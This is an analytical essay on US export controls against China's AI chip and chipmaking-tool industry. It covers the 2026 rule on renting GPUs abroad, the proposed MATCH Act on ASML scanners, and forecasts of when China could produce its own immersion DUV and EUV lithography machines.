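According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier of advanced chips to get a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 760 H100s). Data centres networked to work as a unified whole count as one. Operators already above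 the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

The same rule abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce four months later. As *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes, that scheme was the first to put export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of the most advanced closed models. The controls have therefore become stricter on chips but dropped a restriction on models.

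### How much still gets through

Legal sales are the smallest leak in the controls. American licences reportedly allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 H200s each, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China. So together they could have brought in fewer than 100,000, and they actually brought in far fewer than that.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, long played the problem down, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate he believed that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) cites a report of hundreds of cases in which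 Chinese military bodies sought advanced Nvidia chips, but these cases don't show whether they obtained them or how many chips were smuggled in total.

Renting was probably the largest leak. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. If each processor, with its share of the rack and networking, costs about $50,000, that comes to between 0.9 and 1.2 million processors, most of them faster than an H100. This is a rough upper estimate of what Chinese customers would have rented, since some of the lost sales may be to buyers in the five newly restricted countries with no connection to China. Still, it is several times the middle estimate for smuggling. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips,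 which China has never been allowed to import. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says this training may have happened in data centres abroad.

If the rule works, it closes the biggest loophole in the chip controls. But it requires a licence only when the supplier knows who the end customer is, and a Chinese company could rent 700 H100-equivalents in each of many unconnected data centres. Training a large model on chips split up this way would be awkward, but they would work well for running one for customers. The rule is open for comment until 19 January, so the threshold could still change.

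Servicing also weakens the controls, because it keeps previously imported machines productive. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners (lithography machines), worth more than $25 billion. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips and the rest of China's advanced chipmaking depend on these scanners, which need a steady supply of parts and specialist servicing from ASML.

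### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would end all sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also end servicing of the machines already there. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that the act would give allied governments 150 days to match the American rules, after which foreign companies would face penalties and limits on market access.

In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They were the MATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips are; and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales. The defence bill passes almost every year, so adding measures to it can get them through when they might fail alone. As of 5 December none of the three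 was law. Congress still had to agree on a final text and hoped to vote before the holidays.

The Dutch government has publicly opposed the MATCH Act. In mid-November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later the trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The prime minister has since announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

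China now accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, down from 29% in 2023. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimates a smaller loss, 10% of ASML's 2028 revenue. Japanese toolmakers face the same pressure, and China has already penalised Japan over disputes between the two countries. RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026) records that on 29 June China added 20 Japanese organisations to its export control list, the third such round in six months.

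The Dutch would find it difficult to defy Washington openly, because ASML builds light sources for its machines in San Diego and Washington could withhold them. This gives the United States more leverage than Reagan had over the Siberian pipeline. But ASML could gradually reduce its use of American parts, and a Dutch government forced into a ban would be quicker to drop it once the pressure eased. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies, but nothing reported about the MATCH Act suggests that it would offset them.

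The MATCH Act would make the American commitment firmer, because a later president would find a law harder to undo than today's regulations. But it would also strain the Dutch and Japanese commitments, and the coalition needs all three, so C could easily get shorter.

### Do tighter controls speed up substitution?

ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A factory that can buy an ASML scanner has little reason to try a Chinese prototype that might spoil wafers for months while its makers fix the faults. Once a ban removes the ASML option, the Chinese toolmaker has a guaranteed customer and, more usefully, a working production line on which to find those faults.

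State money makes this affordable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts China's yearly spending on chip manufacturing at the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided about $50 billion. Distrust also matters, because a company that can still buy foreign tools may worry about losing access next year. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American controls led to a broad separation of US and Chinese supply chains. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises research that describes Chinese firms "designing out" American components and "designing around" the controls, which makes the controls less useful as a long-term barrier.

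The controls probably brought S forward, but the size of the effect is a guess because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them. China's national chip fund predates the controls, and @lithos_graphein traces the country's failed attempts at lithography back nearly two decades. Chinese toolmakers had money and political backing for most of that time but still did not produce a competitive immersion scanner. They lacked customers willing to put up with a bad one, which the controls have given them since 2022.

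Supporters of the controls answer that looser rules would help China more. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that compute is now the binding constraint on Chinese AI. Huawei's Ascend chips, the main domestic substitute, have lower memory bandwidth, weaker links between chips and immature software. Selling China better chips would relieve that constraint at once.

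Both sides can be right because a control on any good protects the Chinese firms that make it and hurts those that use it. Banning scanners helps Chinese toolmakers but hurts SMIC, and banning Nvidia's chips helps Huawei but hurts DeepSeek. Loosening the scanner rules would therefore slow Chinese toolmaking but expand Chinese chip production, some of it for AI. SMIC learned to make 7-nanometre chips on imported scanners, so imports have done little to hold back China's chip industry.

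The H200 affair also weakens the case for loosening controls. Thompson's proposal to sell China chips but withhold the machines that make them assumes that imported chips will take customers from Chinese chipmakers. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing refused most of them and kept those customers for Chinese firms. The Cipher Brief describes the conditional sales as an attempt to keep some leverage through access, but Washington gains little leverage from chips that China refuses. Even if earlier controls caused the distrust behind the refusal, lifting them has not removed it.

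Until November, Beijing could keep Nvidia out of the domestic market while its AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. The new rule on renting makes those companies more dependent on Chinese chips. In the short run, Huawei gets more orders than it can fill, because shortages of tools and high-bandwidth memory limit its output. Over time, the extra revenue pays for development, so the rule probably speeds the shift to Chinese chips somewhat, but in the meantime it deprives Chinese AI companies of a great deal of compute.

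### What the models of export controls add

Yoon and co-authors (2026), as summarised by Ansari, model the trade-off as a game in which a government chooses how strict its controls are, and the rival nation and the regulated companies adapt. Very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival keep getting round them. In the model, the most effective controls are in between, with carefully calibrated enforcement and manageable compliance costs for firms.

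A model of this sort shows that there is a best level of control, but not whether today's controls are above or below it. The best level also depends on how long denial has to last, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose stricter controls withhold a larger share of the computing China wants but lead it to find substitutes sooner. Multiplying that share by the number of years before substitution gives the total denial, measured in years of a complete cut-off.

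| Controls | Share withheld | Years until substitution | Denial over the whole period | Denial in the first 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40% | 12 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Moderate | 75% | 9 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Strict | 95% | 6 | 5.7 | 4.8 |

Moderate controls achieve the most in total, but a strategy that needs only five years does best with strict controls, even though they halve the time to substitution compared with loose controls. The argument that strict controls defeat themselves is therefore weak if dangerous AI is expected soon.

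In *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021), sanctions on a chokepoint encourage less productive firms to enter the market, because the leading supplier has left customers unserved. Unless almost all existing and new firms cooperate, the sanction fails and foreign competitors take the business. This supports the MATCH Act's aim of making every supplier follow the same rules, since an American toolmaker's exit from China achieves nothing if a Japanese one takes its place. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise warns that unilateral controls leave gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen. It argues for coordinating controls through alliances, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's 150-day ultimatum.

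### Cutting off the scanners already in China

The section of the MATCH Act that would stop the servicing of chipmaking tools is the most disputed on technical grounds. A ban on new tools takes around five years to affect AI models, but a scanner without replacement parts starts to lose output much sooner, so fewer chips reach data centres. If dangerous AI is expected in 2027 or 2028, stopping servicing is one of the few measures on tools that could still matter.

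@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks ending ASML's servicing of its scanners in China would be an irreversible mistake. While ASML services the scanners, its contracts keep Chinese toolmakers away from them. If ASML stops, a Chinese company such as Shanghai Aishengna could take over the work and study 350 machines part by part. The data the scanners produce about their own operation would be even more valuable. ASML uses this data to improve each generation of machine, and even the factories that run the scanners cannot see it. @lithos_graphein argues that a Chinese toolmaker with this data could learn how to build the banned scanners.

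On this view, China should be allowed to keep buying some immersion scanners, because using them keeps Chinese-made rivals out of its factories. For example, @lithos_graphein says Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced factories. The chips China makes with its current tools will gradually become obsolete, so the US position will improve over time.

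The warning about data should be taken seriously because it comes from someone who knows how these machines improve. But taking a scanner apart is a smaller step towards making one than the argument suggests. China has had these machines for years and could already have taken one or two apart. It would still have to make lenses and moving stages to the same precision. The claim that continued sales would shut out domestic toolmakers forever looks even weaker, because a government that turned away the better H200 chips to help Huawei could also order its factories to use Chinese scanners.

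A cut in Chinese chip output next year is quite valuable if dangerous AI is forecast to be two years away, but the lost secrets matter more if the forecast is fifteen years. A middle course would be to keep ASML's engineers in place but ration the parts and upgrades that raise output, although ASML and the Dutch government would have to agree to it.

### Will politics or substitution end denial first?

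Controls on AI chips and rented computing are more likely to end through a political decision. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* observes that governments now negotiate export controls in trade deals, at some risk to their credibility. In November 2025, for example, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports. Belfield wrote in mid-2025 that chip controls had enough support from both American parties to continue for the foreseeable future. Five months later, the president approved H200 sales to China. Congress may well have wanted tight controls throughout, but the president did not need its agreement.

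The record can also support a more optimistic reading. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of controls expanding "in fits and starts" since October 2022. The loosening of 2025 lasted less than a year in practice and delivered very few chips. A strategy that requires denying China chips for several years might survive a similar lapse, provided Beijing again refused most of the chips it was offered.

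The EUV ban is a different case. It has outlasted two changes of American president and several Dutch governments, and even the Dutch ministers now denouncing the MATCH Act are defending sales of older machines, not EUV. The ban looks more likely to lose its effect through substitution than by being lifted. Immersion DUV falls somewhere in between, though controlling it is complicated by the large number of machines China already has.

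Whether politics or substitution is likely to end the controls first depends on how long the coalition tends to last. Ansari suggests that the concentration of chipmaking on which controls rely might erode between about 2032 and 2036, so take S to be eight years. If the coalition faces a constant yearly risk of breaking up and has a mean lifespan of m years, the chance that it breaks up before substitution is 1 − e^(−8/m). That is 80% for a mean of 5 years, 55% for 10 and 33% for 20. The coalition is more likely than not to break up first if its mean lifespan is below about 11.5 years.

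Under the same assumptions, denial lasts m(1 − e^(−S/m)) years on average, where m is the coalition's mean lifespan and S is the time until China has substitutes. With m at 10 years, cutting S from eight years to six shortens average denial from 5.5 years to 4.5. The loss is one year rather than two because in about half of all cases the coalition would have broken up by then anyway. A measure that tightened controls but cut the coalition's mean lifespan from 10 years to 7 would shorten denial by nearly as much, about 0.7 years, even if Chinese substitutes arrived no sooner.

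If Washington loosens its chip controls, the effect will probably appear first in rented computing, because Chinese companies could sign contracts abroad within weeks and wouldn't need Beijing to let any chips into the country.

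## When could China replace the denied tools and chips?

China will probably be making 7-nanometre chips in volume on its own immersion DUV machines by the mid-2030s, and using its own EUV machines a few years after that. Much earlier dates are in circulation, largely because forecasters confuse three milestones:

- A working prototype produces light, or a few test chips, while its builders look after it.
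- A first sale puts a machine in a chipmaker's factory, where engineers try it on real wafers.
- Commercial volume production begins when a factory depends on such machines for the chips it sells.

Years can pass between a tool's first demonstration and its commercial use. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML shipped demonstration EUV tools from 2006 to 2008, had a full prototype in 2010 and began shipping a machine for volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put it to commercial use in 2019, 13 years after the first demonstration tool. A toolmaker can also stall after building a prototype. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's leading lithography firm, built a prototype of a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since. Substitution requires commercial volume production, so news of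 a prototype or a first sale is weak evidence about when China could achieve it.

### Timing China by ASML's history

The AI Futures Project published its forecast jointly with The Substrate in June 2026. It covers large-scale commercial use in China of domestic immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and, as a separate event, of domestic EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips or better.

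The group estimates the date of each event in two ways. The industry method starts from the year China began and adds the time the world's chip industry took to get from early development to commercial production. The product method matches China's best machine today to the most similar ASML machine, then adds the time ASML and its customers needed from that point. For immersion DUV, China's best machine was a 28-nanometre prototype that SMIC was testing in 2025, made by Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei.

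| Machine | Method | Time the original took | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Industry, early | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7-nanometre production (2018) | 2002, when SMEE was founded | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV | Industry, late | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV tool (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first tool of that type | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | Product, early | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its 7-nanometre-capable NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
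| Immersion DUV | Product, late | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's production in 2018 | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV | Industry, early | 23 years, from the EUV LLC research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5-nanometre production (2020) | 2015, the "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| EUV | Industry, late | The same 23 years | 2021, when Huawei and others began serious work | 2044 |
| EUV | Product, early | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to 2020 | 2025, China's EUV prototype | 2037 |
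| EUV | Product, late | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 demonstration tool to 2020 | 2025 | 2039 |

The industry and product methods both give a midpoint close to 2035 for immersion DUV. For EUV, the industry method gives 2041 and the product method gives 2038.

The group offers these as starting points and lists reasons to adjust them. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon before it settled on tin droplets. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and Chinese projects have hired its former engineers and bought its parts second-hand. The third phase of China's national chip fund aims to invest $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography. Chinese chipmakers might also want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought tens. Researchers at Tsinghua University are trying to make EUV light with a particle accelerator,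 a different light source, though this is a long shot.

Knowing which design worked for ASML probably saves a rival less time than it seems to. ASML had a full prototype in 2010, but its customers needed ten more years to reach 5-nanometre production. During this stage, which chip analyst Dylan Patel calls "production hell", the machines worked but were too inaccurate and unreliable for a factory. A rival can skip the years before the prototype, but the product method includes only two to four of those.

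AI might shorten the later stage. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. S therefore depends partly on A. If a superhuman AI researcher exists by 2028, most of the years in the table will still lie ahead, and any Chinese developer with access to one could use it for lithography research.

However, ASML had better partners than China's toolmakers do. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep EUV development going, and TSMC's engineers helped fix the machines in their own factories. SMIC is smaller and less experienced, and until recently Chinese chipmakers had little interest in domestic scanners. Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, and Trumpf, which makes its lasers, were world leaders before EUV work began, while China's suppliers mostly grew out of university research. Chinese suppliers make less than 1% of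 the light-sensitive film for DUV machines and have barely started on the film for EUV. Weak suppliers look like the most serious reason for delay, since a single missing part can hold up the whole machine.

### Can one company's history support a forecast?

ASML is the only company to have brought EUV to commercial production, so the forecasters had little choice but to use it as their precedent. But their ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty, because the forecasters vary the dates between which they measure ASML's progress and always assume that China moves at the same speed. The next table shows the product method's results at other speeds.

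| China's speed compared with ASML's | Immersion DUV for 7 nanometres | EUV for 5 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as fast | 2037–2042 | 2043–2046 |
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| One and a half times | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

A modest change in speed therefore matters more than all the uncertainty in the original ranges. Nobody knows which row is right, but a follower with a known target, state money and stolen documents is more likely to move faster than ASML did than to match its pace exactly.

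Another reason to favour earlier dates for immersion DUV is that SMIC already has a working 7-nanometre process. The late end of the product range runs to 2018, when TSMC first made 7-nanometre chips in volume. SMIC was selling such chips by 2022, made on ASML's machines. It would have to retune its process for a Chinese scanner, which should be easier than inventing one.

The precedent could also understate how long China will need, because ASML succeeded in commercialising EUV where Nikon and Canon tried and failed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that, with a single case to go on, the latest possible date should be "never". The objection is fair for EUV but weaker for immersion DUV, which both ASML and Nikon mastered.

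The industry method has an additional weakness because someone must choose when an industry started. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes EUV as a 30-year race and focuses mostly on the academics who were in it from the beginning. Using 30 years instead of 23 would move the EUV range to 2045–2051, unless China's start date is also moved back. The product method depends on press reports about secret machines, but it starts from something China has built.

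### Why other forecasters give other dates

According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS expected in September 2026 that China would reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years, and thought it unlikely to develop EUV tools within the next decade. They believed Chinese lithography was about where ASML stood in 2004.

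UBS and the AI Futures Project differ by only a year or two on when immersion DUV would benefit China's AI developers. Their forecasts look some five years apart because UBS dates the making of the machines, while the AI Futures Project dates the making of 7-nanometre chips on them at scale. New tools need around five years to benefit AI developers, so the UBS dates of 2028 to 2031 imply a benefit in 2033 to 2036. The AI Futures Project's milestone already includes most of that delay. Installing the chips and training a model takes another one to two and a half years, which puts the benefit between 2034 and about 2038 on the product method.

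Even that may overstate China's progress, because UBS did not specify 7-nanometre chips. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and the first model of its main immersion line in 2009, a five-year gap that matches the slow end of the UBS range. But TSMC did not make 7-nanometre chips in volume until 2018. If China is now where ASML was in 2004 and moves at the same speed, it will make 7-nanometre chips in volume with its own tools in 2040.

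Patel was more confident in March 2026. Asked whether China would have fully indigenised DUV by 2030, he answered "for sure". He thought output of about 100 machines a year by then was not unlikely, though he called the number a shot in the dark. "Fully indigenised" excludes machines with Japanese lenses or stages, but a domestic machine could meet that standard without being able to make 7-nanometre chips. He expected China to have working EUV tools by 2030 but not to be able to make many. He said ASML took five to seven years to get from that point to mass production, which implies that China would get there between 2035 and 2037. That is close to the forecasts from both UBS and the AI Futures Project.

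Crowds of forecasters have been bolder. In late 2024 RAND, an American research institute, put two questions to volunteers to compare their answers with those of its own analysts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) covered immersion DUV machines, which the industry calls ArFi, and required them to process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model. Its *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set the minimum at 90 wafers an hour. Both questions excluded prototypes.

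Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has several questions on the subject. They have attracted only a few dozen forecasters each:

- Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023) continues "anywhere before 2028".
- Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) turns on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which a single prototype might satisfy.
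- The user DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), in *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?*, requires a machine on offer but no chips.
- Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* has the same deadline of 2033, and a fab is a chip factory.

| Forecasters | Event | Date of forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Immersion DUV machines "capable of high-volume manufacturing" before 2026 | Late 2024 | 37% |
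| RAND Forecasting Initiative | EUV machines "capable of high-volume manufacturing" before 2030 | Late 2024 | 45% |
| Metaculus | Chinese immersion DUV machine in volume production before 2028 | September 2025 | 80% |
| Metaculus | EUV equipment manufactured domestically | June 2026 | Median of May 2027 |
| Metaculus | EUV machine marketed before 2033 | June 2026 | 90% |
| Metaculus | Volume production process using EUV before 2033 | June 2026 | 87% |

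The median of May 2027 reflects the wording of the question. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 16 September 2025. They are very unlikely to have expected commercial EUV within weeks, so many must have been forecasting a prototype.

To have EUV in volume production before 2033, China would have to go from a demonstration tool to 5-nanometre chips about 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast as ASML did. That is possible, but the forecasters' 87% is a high probability to give it. The question may allow imported machines, since its title mentions only a Chinese factory that uses EUV. Forecasters may also have treated marketing a machine and producing chips on it as nearly the same event. They gave the two almost equal odds, though ASML took over a decade to get from the first to the second.

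The evidence so far counts against the crowd forecasts. When the deadline in RAND's immersion DUV question passed in January 2026, the best-known Chinese machine was still a prototype in testing. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts answer, see each other's reasoning and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had. The accuracy comparison can only cover the DUV question, because the EUV deadline is still three years away.

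### The machines China has built

Former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, according to Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (December 2025). The prototype uses parts from older ASML equipment, and a team of around 100 recent graduates takes components apart and reassembles them to learn how to copy them. At the time of Potkin's report, the prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Beijing wants working chips from it by 2028, but TrendForce notes that 2030 is widely seen as more realistic.

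China tends to miss its official targets in this field. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the goals in the technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025" included domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the DUV goal by more than a year and a half, even if starting production counts as meeting it.

China started producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking tools in July 2026. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported this first. Two days later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five machines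 in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. By the end of July, Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, which were 28-nanometre-class and were entering factory trials, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the step as a move towards "limited commercial deployment", which is more accurate than "mass production" for five machines on trial. Of the three milestones, China has reached the first sale.

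The June forecast had already allowed for most of this news, although ChinaTechNews' *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) presented it as an embarrassment for the forecast, then barely a month old. The forecasters knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and they expected its machine to resemble the one ASML launched in 2009. If the 2026 machines are already that good, China is one year ahead of their schedule. After 2009, ASML took six years to build its 7-nanometre-capable model and TSMC took nine to make 7-nanometre chips, so the product method would now give 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036.

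One year's planned output of 20 machines would matter a great deal if they were good enough for 7-nanometre chips, even though China has imported roughly 350 immersion scanners. Suppose each machine exposed 140 wafers an hour and ran 60% of the time, and that a 7-nanometre wafer needed 50 immersion exposures. Each machine would then support about 1,200 wafers a month, and 20 would support nearly 25,000. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, conservatively forecast SMIC's total capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The figure of 50 exposures is only a guess, but any similar figure would lead to the same conclusion.

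The evidence to watch for is therefore the quality of Chinese scanners. A scanner that makes 28-nanometre chips can also pattern the coarser layers of an advanced chip, and SMIC may well use it for those first. If SMIC used Chinese scanners for the finest layers, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Those layers need multi-patterning, which requires precise overlay, meaning that each exposure lines up accurately with the last. In July, JP Morgan analysts named overlay, yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs as what separates a handful of tools from tools fit for volume manufacturing. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also stresses both speed and precision.

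Repeat orders for Chinese scanners would also be good evidence, as long as SMIC can still buy from ASML. If Congress bans those sales, SMIC will buy Chinese scanners whether they are good or not. SMIC selling 7-nanometre chips made mainly on Chinese machines by the end of 2028 would be a clear refutation, because that is at least four years before the earliest date in the product range.

Announcements by the toolmakers themselves are much weaker evidence. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim in November that over 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines were domestic, and that the machines were moving into volume production. The remaining components could include the hardest ones to make, such as the lenses. In late 2023, one of SMEE's shareholders also announced a 28-nanometre machine online, then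 quickly deleted the post.

### How far can China go without EUV?

China can make chips somewhat better than 7 nanometres on immersion DUV machines, but fewer of the chips on each wafer work. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made without EUV, using its newest process, N+3 (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). TechInsights considered it a production-quality phone chip, but did not think the process would work for data-centre AI chips, because they are much larger and too many would be faulty.

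Size matters so much because one badly placed defect can ruin a whole chip, and a larger chip is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

e^(−D × area)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multi-patterning raises D, since each additional exposure brings its own coating and etching and another chance of misalignment. Suppose that a factory using EUV has 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, and that drawing the same layers in four immersion exposures each raises this to 0.4.

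| Chip | One EUV exposure per layer | Four immersion exposures per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 square centimetre | 90% good | 67% good |
| AI processor, 6 square centimetres | 55% good | 9% good |

With these invented numbers, multi-patterning reduces the phone maker's output of good chips by about a quarter and the AI chipmaker's by more than four-fifths. Real losses are smaller, because designers build in spare circuits and can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Losses also shrink as a factory gains experience. But the table shows how SMIC can succeed with a phone chip and still struggle with an AI chip on the same production line.

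Multi-patterning also uses up scanner time. A machine that must expose each layer four times finishes a quarter as many layers in a day, so a limited stock of scanners limits how many chips China can make as well as how good they are. A state that cares more about AI than about profit can accept more discarded chips and buy more machines, but only up to a point while it depends on imported machines.

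Another workaround is to join several dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package. Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of its main AI chips, combines two. Patel notes that Huawei can improve packaging faster than it can shrink circuits, but that makers of 3-nanometre chips can probably use any packaging method that works at 7 nanometres. Two dies do twice the work of one, but they use twice the silicon and more than twice the power of a single modern die that is as fast as the pair. Packaging therefore helps China build a powerful chip but doesn't make computing cheap.

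### Memory is a tighter limit than lithography

China's AI chip output currently depends more on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than on scanners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026, although the memory makers CXMT and YMTC were having a record year in ordinary memory. Huawei ships HBM under its own name, but nobody has said publicly who makes it.

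By rough arithmetic, SMIC has ample capacity to make Huawei's AI processors. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026 (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). If 90 dies fit on a wafer and only 30% of them work, that takes about 5,000 wafers a month, or 8% of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC. Even at a 10% yield, it would take only a quarter of that capacity. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025 and forecast that its capacity would grow to 80,000 wafers a month in 2027.

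China has made more progress with other tools than with lithography. Before the American restrictions of 2022, American suppliers provided about half the equipment in YMTC's factories, and the company is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. TrendForce reports that Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, which gives local suppliers a growing market. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET conclude that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint". They are right about the long run, because China can't keep adding advanced factories without scanners. Over the next year or two, however, a memory shortage will probably limit AI chip production before lithography does.

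### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the year before. CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, so the plan comes to about 360,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom supplied Google with 2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it would take less than three weeks to match Huawei's planned output for the year.

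Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In 2027, it expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's best, on paper. In November, Epoch found that Huawei's largest known data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

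Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not supply enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. It also brought forward the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The November rule on rented chips will widen the shortfall, since it may deprive Chinese companies of far more computing power than the 910C plan would supply.

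Advances in Chinese memory could raise Huawei's output sooner than advances in Chinese lithography. If CXMT or another Chinese company learned to make high-bandwidth memory in volume, Huawei could make more chips without waiting for Chinese scanners. SemiAnalysis thought Ascend production would take at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, four times what the 2026 plan seems to need. Four times the planned 910C output would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than Broadcom's shipments for Google in one quarter.

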